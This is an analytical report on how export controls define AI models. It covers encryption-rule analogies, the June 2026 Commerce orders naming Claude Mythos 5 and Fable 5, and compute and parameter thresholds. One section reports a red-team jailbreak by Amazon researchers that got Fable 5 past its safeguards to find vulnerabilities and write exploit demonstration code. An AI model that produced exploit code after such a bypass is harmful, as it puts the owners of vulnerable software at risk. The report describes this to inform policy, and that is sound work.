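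BIS's current rules combine both approaches. A product whose encryption the user can easily change needs a formal review. In BIS's *Technical Questionnaire for Encryption and Other "Information Security" Items*, applicants must explain how they prevent users from altering the algorithms, the handling of keys or the range of possible keys. BIS also controls the means of unlocking a product's encryption. If a manufacturer ships software with its encryption switched off and later sells a licence key to switch it on, that key is itself a controlled item. The definition covers only mechanisms that the manufacturer provides, so an outsider's patch like Fortify would not count.

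For Model A the question matters most in case (f), the same weights sold with two sets of safeguards. If officials judged each product as shipped, a control on dangerous behaviour might cover the permissive version but not the cautious one. If they judged what a buyer could easily make, the control would cover both whenever the buyer received the weights, because a buyer can discard an outside filter and may be able to train away refusals. Officials would then need a measure of "easily", such as a cost or a number of training operations.

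The test for open interfaces could not separate risky models from harmless ones. Anyone who holds a weights file can alter it, so every model transferred as weights would have an open interface.

### "Required" and "specially designed"

Many entries on the Commerce Control List cover technology or software only if it is "required" for a listed product. BIS limits this word to the portion of the technology or software that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. In its example, a product is controlled if it operates at 400 MHz or above. A manufacturer using technologies A, B and C can reach only 399 MHz, but adding D and E allows it to reach 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required", even though the manufacturer uses all five.

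This works when someone can add and remove ingredients one at a time, but training blends them. Suppose a rule controlled models at 10^26 training operations. Model A crossed that line after about 33.3 trillion of its 50 trillion tokens, so by the logic of the example only the last 16.7 trillion made it controlled. But the later training worked only because of what the model had already learned, and nobody could extract that training's contribution as a separate file. Checkpoint (a), saved at 30 trillion tokens, would be treated like technologies A, B and C, although most of the training was already done.

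The adapter (d) fits the test much better. A developer can run Model A with and without the adapter. If only the combination has a capability that a rule controls, the adapter is plausibly "required" for that capability, however small the file is.

"Specially designed" is a broader phrase, used in entries that cover parts and accessories, and BIS applies it in two stages. The first stage covers items whose development gave them properties peculiarly responsible for the listed performance, as well as any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed commodity. The second stage then excludes ordinary screws and wire, regardless of their use. It also excludes parts that match the function and performance of one already in production for an uncontrolled product, and parts or software developed for general use. An exporter who relies on the intended use must have documents from the time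 of development to prove it.

BIS does not treat an item as specially designed for detonating explosives just because someone could use it that way. It gives the example of a garage-door opener, which sends a coded electrical signal that could set off explosives. The opener does not qualify because its range is short and its coding is simpler than detonation equipment normally needs.

Read literally, the second half of the first stage would not cover an adapter made for Model A, even though the adapter looks like a typical accessory. That half concerns items used with a *commodity*, and BIS classed controlled weights as technology, which its definitions separate from commodities. The adapter would have to qualify under the first half, based on its own properties.

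General-purpose models would cause more trouble. For example, an entry might control software "specially designed" for attacking computer networks. Model A's developer could probably produce old planning documents showing that it set out to build a general assistant. If officials treated the weights as software, A might qualify for a release from control even if it were very good at such attacks. If they treated the weights as technology, that release would not be available, since it covers only parts, accessories and software.

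### Controlled content inside a foreign product

An American component can end up inside a product that a foreign company makes and sells. The *de minimis* rule decides whether American controls follow the component there. Under BIS's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, the foreign company first classifies each American item in its product. It then works out which of them would need a licence if shipped separately to the same destination. Those items are the controlled content, and the company compares their value with the price of the whole product:

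controlled share = value of controlled American content ÷ price of the foreign product × 100%

If a German program sells for $1,000 and includes $150 of controlled American software, the controlled share is 15%. American rules would not apply to a sale in India, because the share is under the usual limit of 25%, but they would apply to a sale in Iran, because the limit for embargoed countries is 10%.

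The limit can also be zero. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* applies that limit to certain military items bound for countries under an American arms embargo, and its *De minimis U.S. content* applies it to some foreign-made computers that contain controlled American chips.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) set no minimum for encryption either, unless the government agreed in writing. By 2019 foreign companies could use the ordinary percentages if the American encryption in their products had met certain conditions, such as an earlier classification by BIS. LegalFix's *Section 734.4*, which reproduces the 2019 text, adds that published source code need not count towards the total. So for encryption, officials came to care more about whether they had already reviewed the American code in a product than about how much of it there was.

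The calculation can't start for a closed-weight AI model, which has no market price because its owner doesn't sell the weights. Training operations might substitute for price. If a foreign company made the fine-tune (b), about 97% of the total operations would be A's, and the answer would be clear. There is no clear answer for the student (e). It contains none of A's weights, so its controlled share could be zero, but A's share would be about 70% if the company counted the operations A used to generate the training text (roughly 10^25, compared with 4.2 × 10^24 to train the student).

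### Classifying products and their new versions

Most of BIS's detailed rules on encryption are in its *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*. In the February 2025 version, an exporter goes through the following steps.

1. The exporter checks whether the product falls under one of the encryption entries. If it does, the exporter needs a licence for every country except Canada, according to BIS, unless an exception applies. The main one is License Exception ENC, which never covers embargoed countries.
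2. Some transfers under that exception need no paperwork. An American company can send encryption to its own foreign subsidiaries, for example, and let their employees use it to develop new products.
3. For most other products, the maker classifies the product itself and can export it at once. If the product also meets the "mass-market" note, it moves to an entry with much lighter controls. The note requires that the public can buy the product without restriction through ordinary retail channels, that users can't easily change its encryption, and that they can install it without much help.
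4. More sensitive products need a formal request to BIS. They include high-capacity network equipment, unpublished source code, tools for breaking encryption or penetrating networks, open cryptographic interfaces and products that use unpublished ciphers. The request also goes to a coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. If BIS has not objected after 30 days, the company may export to the customers and countries allowed for that type of product, though BIS can stop the clock to ask for more information.
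5. By 1 February each year, companies send BIS a list of the products that they classified themselves in the previous calendar year. Those with nothing new must send an email to that effect. For the more sensitive products, companies must generally report sales twice a year, with the names of the buyers.

BIS has moved towards self-classification over time. Its *Encryption Export Controls Revision of License Exception ENC and Mass Market Eligibility* (2010) replaced the 30-day wait for less sensitive products with the yearly report. Its *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) dropped that report for most mass-market products, and also dropped the notice that people had to send before publishing most source code, according to the law-firm summary *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*.

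For products that have been through a formal request, BIS also lists the changes that call for another one.

| Change to the product | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| A new algorithm, or a faster encrypted data rate that affects which provision applies | File a new request |
| A patch, upgrade, new release or bundling with other software | No new request |
| A new name | No new request |
| An updated encryption component in an otherwise unchanged product | No new request |
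| A longer key and no other change to the encryption | Report it before exporting, but file no new request |

BIS presumably still expects a company to submit a new cipher for review, even if it calls the cipher an "upgrade". The first row is about what the encryption does, and the others cover changes that normally don't affect that. The last row is striking, given the history of key length. A company now only has to certify that it changed nothing else about the encryption, and give the earlier approval number and the new length.

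Under the definition of "specially designed", a commodity in production also stays in production when its maker improves its reliability, lowers its cost or enhances its features. If a new model changes the commodity's "basic performance or capability", it returns to development, and the maker may no longer be able to rely on the old version's status.

Some of Model A's relatives fit these rules quite well. The two products in (f) have the same weights under different names, and a name change needs no new request. The 4-bit copy (c) resembles a new release in a smaller format, and its developer could test both versions to show that little had changed. The rules don't cover the checkpoint (a), because they apply only to later versions of a product that officials have reviewed. The student (e) would count as a new product with no earlier classification to rely on.

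The fine-tune (b) is the hardest case. When a company makes a minor change to a product's encryption, BIS asks for a reference to the earlier review and a clear description of the change. An engineer can write that description from the source code, which shows whether the product calls a different cipher. Comparing the weights of A and (b) could produce as many as 2.5 trillion small differences, none of them labelled. Researchers can sometimes infer the subject of a fine-tune by comparing how the two models process the same text, but they have no method for listing everything the model gained or lost.

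The developer can report the data, the number of tokens and the purpose of the training, and it can test abilities that it expects to have changed. But training on one subject can affect a model's behaviour on others, and the developer may not think to test for those effects. It therefore could not honestly assure BIS that nothing else about the relevant function has changed, which is the assurance BIS accepts for a longer encryption key.

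## Defining by name: the June 2026 orders on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 by naming them in a letter to their developer, Anthropic. It did not count their training operations, trace their lineage or place them on the Commerce Control List. Anthropic knew within hours which products to switch off, but nobody outside the department could tell what the order would mean for an earlier checkpoint, a later version or a competitor's model of similar ability.

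### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic had launched the models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was for members of Project Glasswing, a small group of companies that defend networks and critical software. They had been using a predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, since April. Fable 5 was for everyone and came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. The classifiers redirect these requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

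Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor.

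A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a licence for any export of "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination or any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

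Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 in a second letter. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, let Anthropic supply "the Claude Mythos 5 Model" without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 of these organisations, all American. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models.

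According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic promised in return to find and deal with security risks, alert officials to malicious activity, and help write standards for later models. In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic committed to giving officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, telling them quickly about significant jailbreaks, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and working towards a voluntary standard for the industry. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but blocks harmless coding requests more often. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

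### A letter in place of a list entry

The recipient of an is-informed letter does not have to classify the product, because an official has already decided that it needs a licence. Commerce's earlier letters, mostly about chips, imposed licence requirements on dealings with specific foreign parties, according to Just Security. Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner in the world but applied only to the two models it named.

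Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers that Lutnick cited. One lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to its regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a Reuters report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export-control expert said Commerce had never used the second power.

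Lutnick did not assign the models an ECCN, and he had no obvious one to assign. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the entry for model weights came from the January 2025 rule that the administration had disowned. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. Nor did Lutnick identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use, although the legal definition of technology depends on such a link. The names therefore had to do nearly all the work of describing the item. (Whether a foreigner's remote use of a model counts as an export at all is a separate dispute.)

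### One model under two names

Anthropic described Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "the same underlying model", with some safeguards removed from Mythos 5. The safeguards distinguish the two and are the reason for their different names, according to a footnote to the launch announcement. This is very close to case (f), in which a developer sells Model A's weights as two products with different safeguards.

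The match may not be exact. "Underlying model" most naturally means identical weights, but Anthropic did not say the weights were identical, and it lists training the model to decline dangerous requests among Fable 5's defences. If only Fable 5 received some of that training, the two models' weights differ slightly and Fable 5 is closer to a fine-tune, case (b). Reporters described the relationship in several ways. Stanciuc wrote that Fable 5 was built on Mythos 5, while Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, called Mythos 5 a version of Fable 5 without some of the safeguards.

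Lutnick's 12 June letter named both products and barred every foreigner from both, so it did not matter whether they shared weights. It mattered after the second letter, on 26 June. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could receive the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" without a licence but not the Fable 5 model. If the two products share their weights, a Canadian engineer at the company who opened the weights file on 27 June would have been doing something the second letter permitted and the first still prohibited.

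Commerce can hardly have meant to prohibit it, and the contradiction disappears if each name stood for a product as sold, including its safeguards and intended customers. Fable 5 went to anyone with an account, while Mythos 5 went to organisations that the government had approved. On that reading, it made sense for the version with fewer safeguards to return first. Semafor had reported American concern that one organisation with access to Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China, so officials evidently cared who the users were. But on the same reading, the licensed item was a combination of weights, filters and a customer list, which is more than technology as the regulations define it.

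Anthropic was also planning a third version, for biologists, which would keep the cybersecurity safeguards and drop those for biology and chemistry. Its launch announcement calls this version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. If the programme had started that week, whether an approved laboratory needed a licence to use it could have depended on which name Anthropic chose.

### Which other versions the names covered

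The first letter described the controlled item in two ways. Harvard Law Review quotes the full description, "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The sentence imposing the licence requirement used a shorter one, "the Mythos or Fable models", without the number. Read literally, the two descriptions differ on whether several related models are controlled.

| Version | Under the two full names | Under "the Mythos or Fable models" |
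|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Not covered | Covered |
| An internal checkpoint saved before Mythos 5 was finished | Unclear | Unclear |
| A later fine-tune of Mythos 5 | Unclear | Covered if it kept the family name, otherwise unclear |
| A copy of Fable 5 under a new name | Covered only if the name refers to the model and not to the label | The same |
| Fable 5 with the new classifier | Covered until Commerce withdrew the order | The same |
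| Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A student trained on Fable 5's answers | Not covered | Not covered |

The short phrase is best read as referring back to the full names. Anthropic seems to have read it that way, since it announced the suspension of only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. "Covered Models", the term in the second letter, presumably means the same two models. Lutnick reserved the right to "adjust the scope of license requirements" on them. That would let him tighten the terms for those two, but it would be an unusual way to add a third model.

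Checkpoints of a closed-weight model would normally matter little here, because customers never see them. But this order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom may well handle unfinished models. A checkpoint has no product name and may date from before the company had picked one. The same engineers could also have been working in June on a successor trained from Mythos 5's weights. The letter mentioned neither checkpoints nor successors, so a company could have argued that the order did not cover them, though a cautious one would have kept these engineers away from both.

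Renaming a model would be a weak way around the orders. BIS already disregards a change of name when it decides whether an encryption product needs a new review, and it would surely have treated a renamed copy of Fable 5 the same way. It could also have sent another letter the same day.

The redeployed Fable 5 raises the reverse problem, since its name stayed the same while its safeguards changed. InfoQ (2026) quotes Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the flaw, so that officials could lift the control and Fable could go "back into general release". So the administration objected to a flaw in the safeguards, but the order named the model, and fixing the flaw did not end the order. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement would remain in effect until BIS revised or rescinded it by another letter. If Lutnick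 had described the flaw instead of naming the model, Anthropic could have argued that the new classifier took Fable 5 outside the order.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released upgraded models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces a further version with its own identifier for software developers. Commerce had withdrawn the order by then, so no official had to decide whether an order naming Fable 5 also covered Fable 5.2. Had the order still been in force, Anthropic would have had good grounds for treating the new models as outside it, and Commerce could have settled the matter by naming them as well.

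The wording thus settled the status of two products on sale on a particular day, and anyone with a question about related models had to ask Commerce.

### Why an official might prefer a name

Naming a model is attractive because it is fast. A public rule can take months, and officials must first agree on a description that fits the dangerous models and few others, while Lutnick's letter took effect on delivery. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, later told a House committee that the department had not put the letter through an interagency review and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but need not formally approve an is-informed letter.

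An order that names a model is also clear to the company that receives it. Anthropic did not have to estimate Fable 5's training compute or run any tests to learn whether the order applied to its two newest products. Its practical difficulty was identifying its foreign users. In this case, the order had to be clear only to Anthropic, because Anthropic could cut off access everywhere, including on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a dozen firms had held their own copies of the weights, Commerce would have had to find and inform each of them.

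A control that names a model sets no threshold for developers to stay just under, whereas companies designed software to fit the 40-bit limit on encryption keys. A named control is also easy to remove. The order on Fable 5 lasted eighteen days, while officials spent eight years raising and then largely abandoning their limits on key length, and the old numbers are still in the regulations.

An official can only name a model he knows about. Commerce learned of the jailbreak after Fable 5 had gone on sale, and could still stop its use because the weights had never left the servers Anthropic and its partners control. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, a letter on 12 June would have come too late to stop the model's use. Control by name therefore depends heavily on the government seeing models early. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may voluntarily show the government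 new models up to 30 days before release. Even that may not be enough, since a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before the launch.

### No rule for anyone else

Other developers received no notice. They learned the terms from journalists who had seen the letter, and could not tell from those terms whether their own models were at risk. Rozenshtein calls the export letter "standardless" and notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

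Four members of Congress, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, raised the problem with Lutnick in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer or model, whether other public models had it, including open-weight ones, and whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters. The letter refers to "a single AI model" in one place and "those models" in another.

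They requested a reply by 26 June. Commerce does not appear to have published one, but on 30 June Anthropic gave its own answer to the question about other models. It found in tests that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and many others could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Every model it tried, down to the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

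Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, which covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5. In the same post, the company describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If officials were worried about the behaviour in Amazon's report, the order made little sense, because many weaker models could do the same. If they took the jailbreak as a sign that someone might reach the capabilities behind the safeguards, and that was their worry, there may have been no equivalent on the market. The name fits both explanations, so another developer can't tell from it which one to prepare for.

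Kessler's testimony in July did not resolve this. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call, as press reports about Amazon's chief executive had suggested. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. In S&P Global's account, he did not compare Fable 5 with any other company's model.

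Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An order naming two models could therefore influence developers whose models it did not cover. At the administration's request, OpenAI had already limited its release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, on the same day that Commerce partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5. The request gave officials some control over an equivalent model without a second letter, but it left OpenAI with no published standard to meet and no order to challenge.

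Controlling a model by name also makes it easy to single out one company, and hard for that company to show it was singled out. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reports speculation that the June order was part of the same dispute, but nothing in the letters proves it. A public rule with a stated criterion would at least have let outsiders check whether any models that met it were left uncontrolled.

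As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish them under 0Y521, a holding category in the ECCN system, where every developer could see them. Just Security notes that is-informed letters have often preceded public restrictions. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on the release of advanced models, though he told a Republican member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

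A court might have forced Commerce to explain what it had controlled. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington and asked the court to set the order aside. The San Jose company builds drafting software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

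Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), says any company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The case ended without a ruling on whether Commerce may treat a named model as a controlled item, or on what that name covers.

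## Defining by size: training compute and parameter counts

A control based on size gives every developer the same notice, because anyone who knows a model's training compute or parameter count can compare it with the rule's threshold. Officials can also restrict models they don't yet know about. The United States adopted such a control in January 2025 but never enforced it. China proposed one in October 2026.

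### The American entry for model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created entry 4E091, which controlled the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations", unless the developer had published the parameters. Parameters meant any value that the model learned during training. The entry also covered closed-weight models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. The framework took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply.

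Exporters needed a licence for every country. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and refuse the rest. But companies based in the United States or one of the 18 could send weights to their own operations in most of the world without a licence if they met certain security conditions.

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". It reasoned that performance depends largely on the number of parameters and the amounts of data and compute, and that developers fix a compute budget before they start training. An exporter would therefore know well before any transfer whether a model was likely to exceed the threshold. BIS added that more compute is associated with better performance "given a fixed model architecture", which is a large qualification because developers keep changing their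 architectures. It said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

The threshold of 10^26 operations was a guess about the next generation of models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* places GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, the leading models of 2023 and early 2024, at about 10^25 operations. Government experts expected models trained with ten times as much compute to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS thought controlling models below the threshold was pointless because they were already stored around the world and foreign companies offered them too.

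### A line that rose with published models

The first of the entry's two notes on open-weight models extended the exemption for published weights to weights derived from them, unless a developer had added a great deal of further training. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time. It also thought the benefits of open models, for small research groups and translation companies among others, outweighed the risks for now.

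The second note exempted some closed models as well. In effect, it meant that the entry controlled a closed model only if

C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ R

where C is the model's own training compute and R is the number of operations that someone would need to match the best published model, using the most efficient published methods. "Best" meant most capable on a combination of widely used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

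Suppose a company publishes a new model and officials estimate that matching it would take 3 × 10^26 operations. The threshold rises to that figure without any amendment to the regulations, and Model A, at 1.5 × 10^26, no longer needs a licence. R is still 3 × 10^26 even if the publisher wasted compute and used 5 × 10^26. The note also doesn't require the publisher to be American, so a Chinese laboratory could have raised the American threshold by releasing a good enough model.

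BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. This was a sensible way to keep the threshold current, which officials never managed for encryption, where the limit on key length stayed fixed until someone changed the rule. But BIS described the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, while the entry compared training compute. The two measures would agree only if closed developers had no better methods than the published ones, and BIS said in the same document that their methods were better. A company with good secret methods could have used fewer than R operations to train a model more capable than anything published, and exported it freely.

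To give exporters certainty, BIS also specified that R should not fall as training methods improved, so the threshold could rise but not drop.

An exporter could hardly estimate R alone. The note let the exporter rely on guidance from BIS, or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if they had published one. Otherwise the exporter had to ask BIS for a classification. The number in the entry's title therefore depended on an official judgement about the state of the whole field.

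The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. It formally did so on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that BIS never enforced the rule, so no company had to apply this arrangement. The document's new controls restrict both chips and the computing power that overseas data centres supply to Chinese companies. They make it harder to train and run advanced models, but they don't define a controlled model.

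### What counts as an operation

The rescinded entry is still useful because its counting instructions are more detailed than the usual one-line threshold. BIS illustrated the formula 6 × N × D with a worked example, counting each multiplication and each addition as a separate operation.

The example shows that a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, even though processors commonly carry out both as one instruction. The difference could decide Model A's status, because counting instructions would give 7.5 × 10^25, which is under the threshold, while BIS's method gives 1.5 × 10^26.

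Other counting choices can change a total by a similar amount. To save memory, many training programs discard forward-pass results and recalculate them when needed. This adds about two operations per weight for each token, which would raise A's total to 2 × 10^26. BIS wanted a count "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations", so the repeated work probably didn't count. Using all of A's 2.5 trillion parameters in the formula, instead of only the active ones, would make the total five times too high.

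The entry counted every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A suitable chip can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training could reach the 10^26 threshold in about half the time on the same machines. BIS's controls on chips, by contrast, multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits, so that a chip doesn't look more powerful merely because it works with shorter numbers.

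Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count because the model generates its own training data. Suppose A's developer uses A to generate 16 trillion tokens of attempted answers, which takes 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and then trains it on the best 2 trillion, which takes 6 × 10^24. The entry counted "any subsequent training", which includes the operations used to train on the selected answers. Generating the answers could be classed as a step of training, which counted, or as part of data collection, which did not.

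A third technical note covers synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model or its variants, the exporter had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations spent training it. The note treats different checkpoints of one model as variants of each other, so it seems to cover a model that writes its own practice answers. In the example, those answers account for only about 4% of A's training, so the 1.6 × 10^25 operations spent writing them would not count. As developers spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning, more of them would pass 10% and have to add the operations spent writing answers.

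The student (e) took only 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train, but all of its data came from A. Under the same note, the exporter would have to add about 10^25 operations for generating that data and 1.5 × 10^26 for training A, for a total of about 1.64 × 10^26. BIS did not allow any operation to be counted twice, so if a student had several related teachers, the exporter would count their common ancestor's compute only once.

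BIS did not mention discarded runs. Developers train many small models to choose their settings, abandon some large runs that go wrong, and repeat work when a machine fails. The most natural reading is that only the operations that produced the exported weights count. This makes sense if the total is meant to indicate what the model can do, since a failed run adds nothing to the model's abilities. But the total would understate the compute a rival starting from scratch might need.

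A company could answer most of these questions in its own favour without lying. The answers hardly matter for a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, but they could put a model near 10^26 on either side of the threshold.

### China's three tests

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部、科技部, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* [Announcement No. 48], 2026). Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

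Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese news magazine, sets out the tests for large models. A model's core technology is restricted if it meets any one of them:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is at a world-leading level, which means a place in the top ten.

The ministries also propose separate tests for AI agents, as well as restrictions and bans that depend on the sensitivity of the training data, whatever the model's size.

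The first number is the same as the American one. Chinese officials could easily read the American rule, because the government-affiliated institute CCID (赛迪智库) published a translation, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), which it hoped would be useful to government departments. The drafters may have copied the figure or just wanted a round number near the frontier. Read literally, their version is slightly narrower, since it counts only floating-point operations while BIS counted all "mathematical operations". Training that used integer arithmetic would fall outside it, though developers mostly train with floating-point numbers.

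The proposal doesn't name any models, as Chan (2026) points out in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Rong applies the tests to four leading models.

| Model | Size and rank | Weights | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Over 2 trillion parameters | Published | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion parameters | Open version published | Open version exempt |
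| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion parameters | Closed | Restricted |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 1.6 trillion parameters, but in the top ten | Published | Exempt |

DeepSeek's model is below the parameter threshold but still among the world's best, which shows why the drafters might have wanted more than one test. The choice of tests makes little practical difference, though, because the ministries exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, and most of China's best-known models are open-weight. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Caixin (财新网), says that exporters would need a licence for new releases but would get one automatically.

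The proposal also excludes selling access to a restricted model through an app or a programming interface. It mostly covers private transfers of closed models, by selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, or installing unpublished weights on a customer's foreign servers. Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Chinese officials blocked the deal. There is little reason for a size test aimed at such sales to cover models that anyone can download.

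The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. In the meantime, exporters must register before they transfer any of the listed technologies, including in deals already under way. Companies therefore have to decide now whether a model meets tests that may still change. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered by 23 October and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster.

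### Why parameter counts mislead

An official who has the weights file can check a model's parameter count, which is a great advantage over training compute, but the count is a worse guide to what the model can do.

Sparse designs are the main reason. Model A has 2.5 trillion parameters but uses 500 billion of them on each token. A rival could train a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, with 500 billion parameters and the same 50 trillion tokens. That would take the same amount of compute, and the result might be about as capable, but it would have only a quarter of the parameters needed to reach China's line. A developer could also build a model with 2 trillion parameters, use 20 billion of them on each token, and train it on a trillion tokens. Training it would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, about 1/800 of the compute line. The model would probably be mediocre, but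 the parameter test would still restrict it.

Smaller models trained for longer are a second problem. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares two dense models from DeepMind. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Training each model took between 5 and 6 × 10^23 operations, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, so developers have a commercial reason to stay well under a parameter threshold, even if they aren't trying to avoid regulation.

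The parameter test handles some kinds of compression better than others. The 4-bit copy (c) takes up 1.25 terabytes instead of 5 but still has 2.5 trillion parameters, so the parameter test gives the right answer where a test based on file size would not. However, an official would have to count the individual weights, because software often packs eight 4-bit weights into one 32-bit number, and a program that counted the stored numbers would find only 312.5 billion. Pruning is a more serious problem because it removes weights altogether. If an exporter deleted a quarter of A's experts (the parallel blocks that hold most of its weights), the copy would have about 1.9 trillion parameters and would fall below the threshold, perhaps with only a modest loss of quality.

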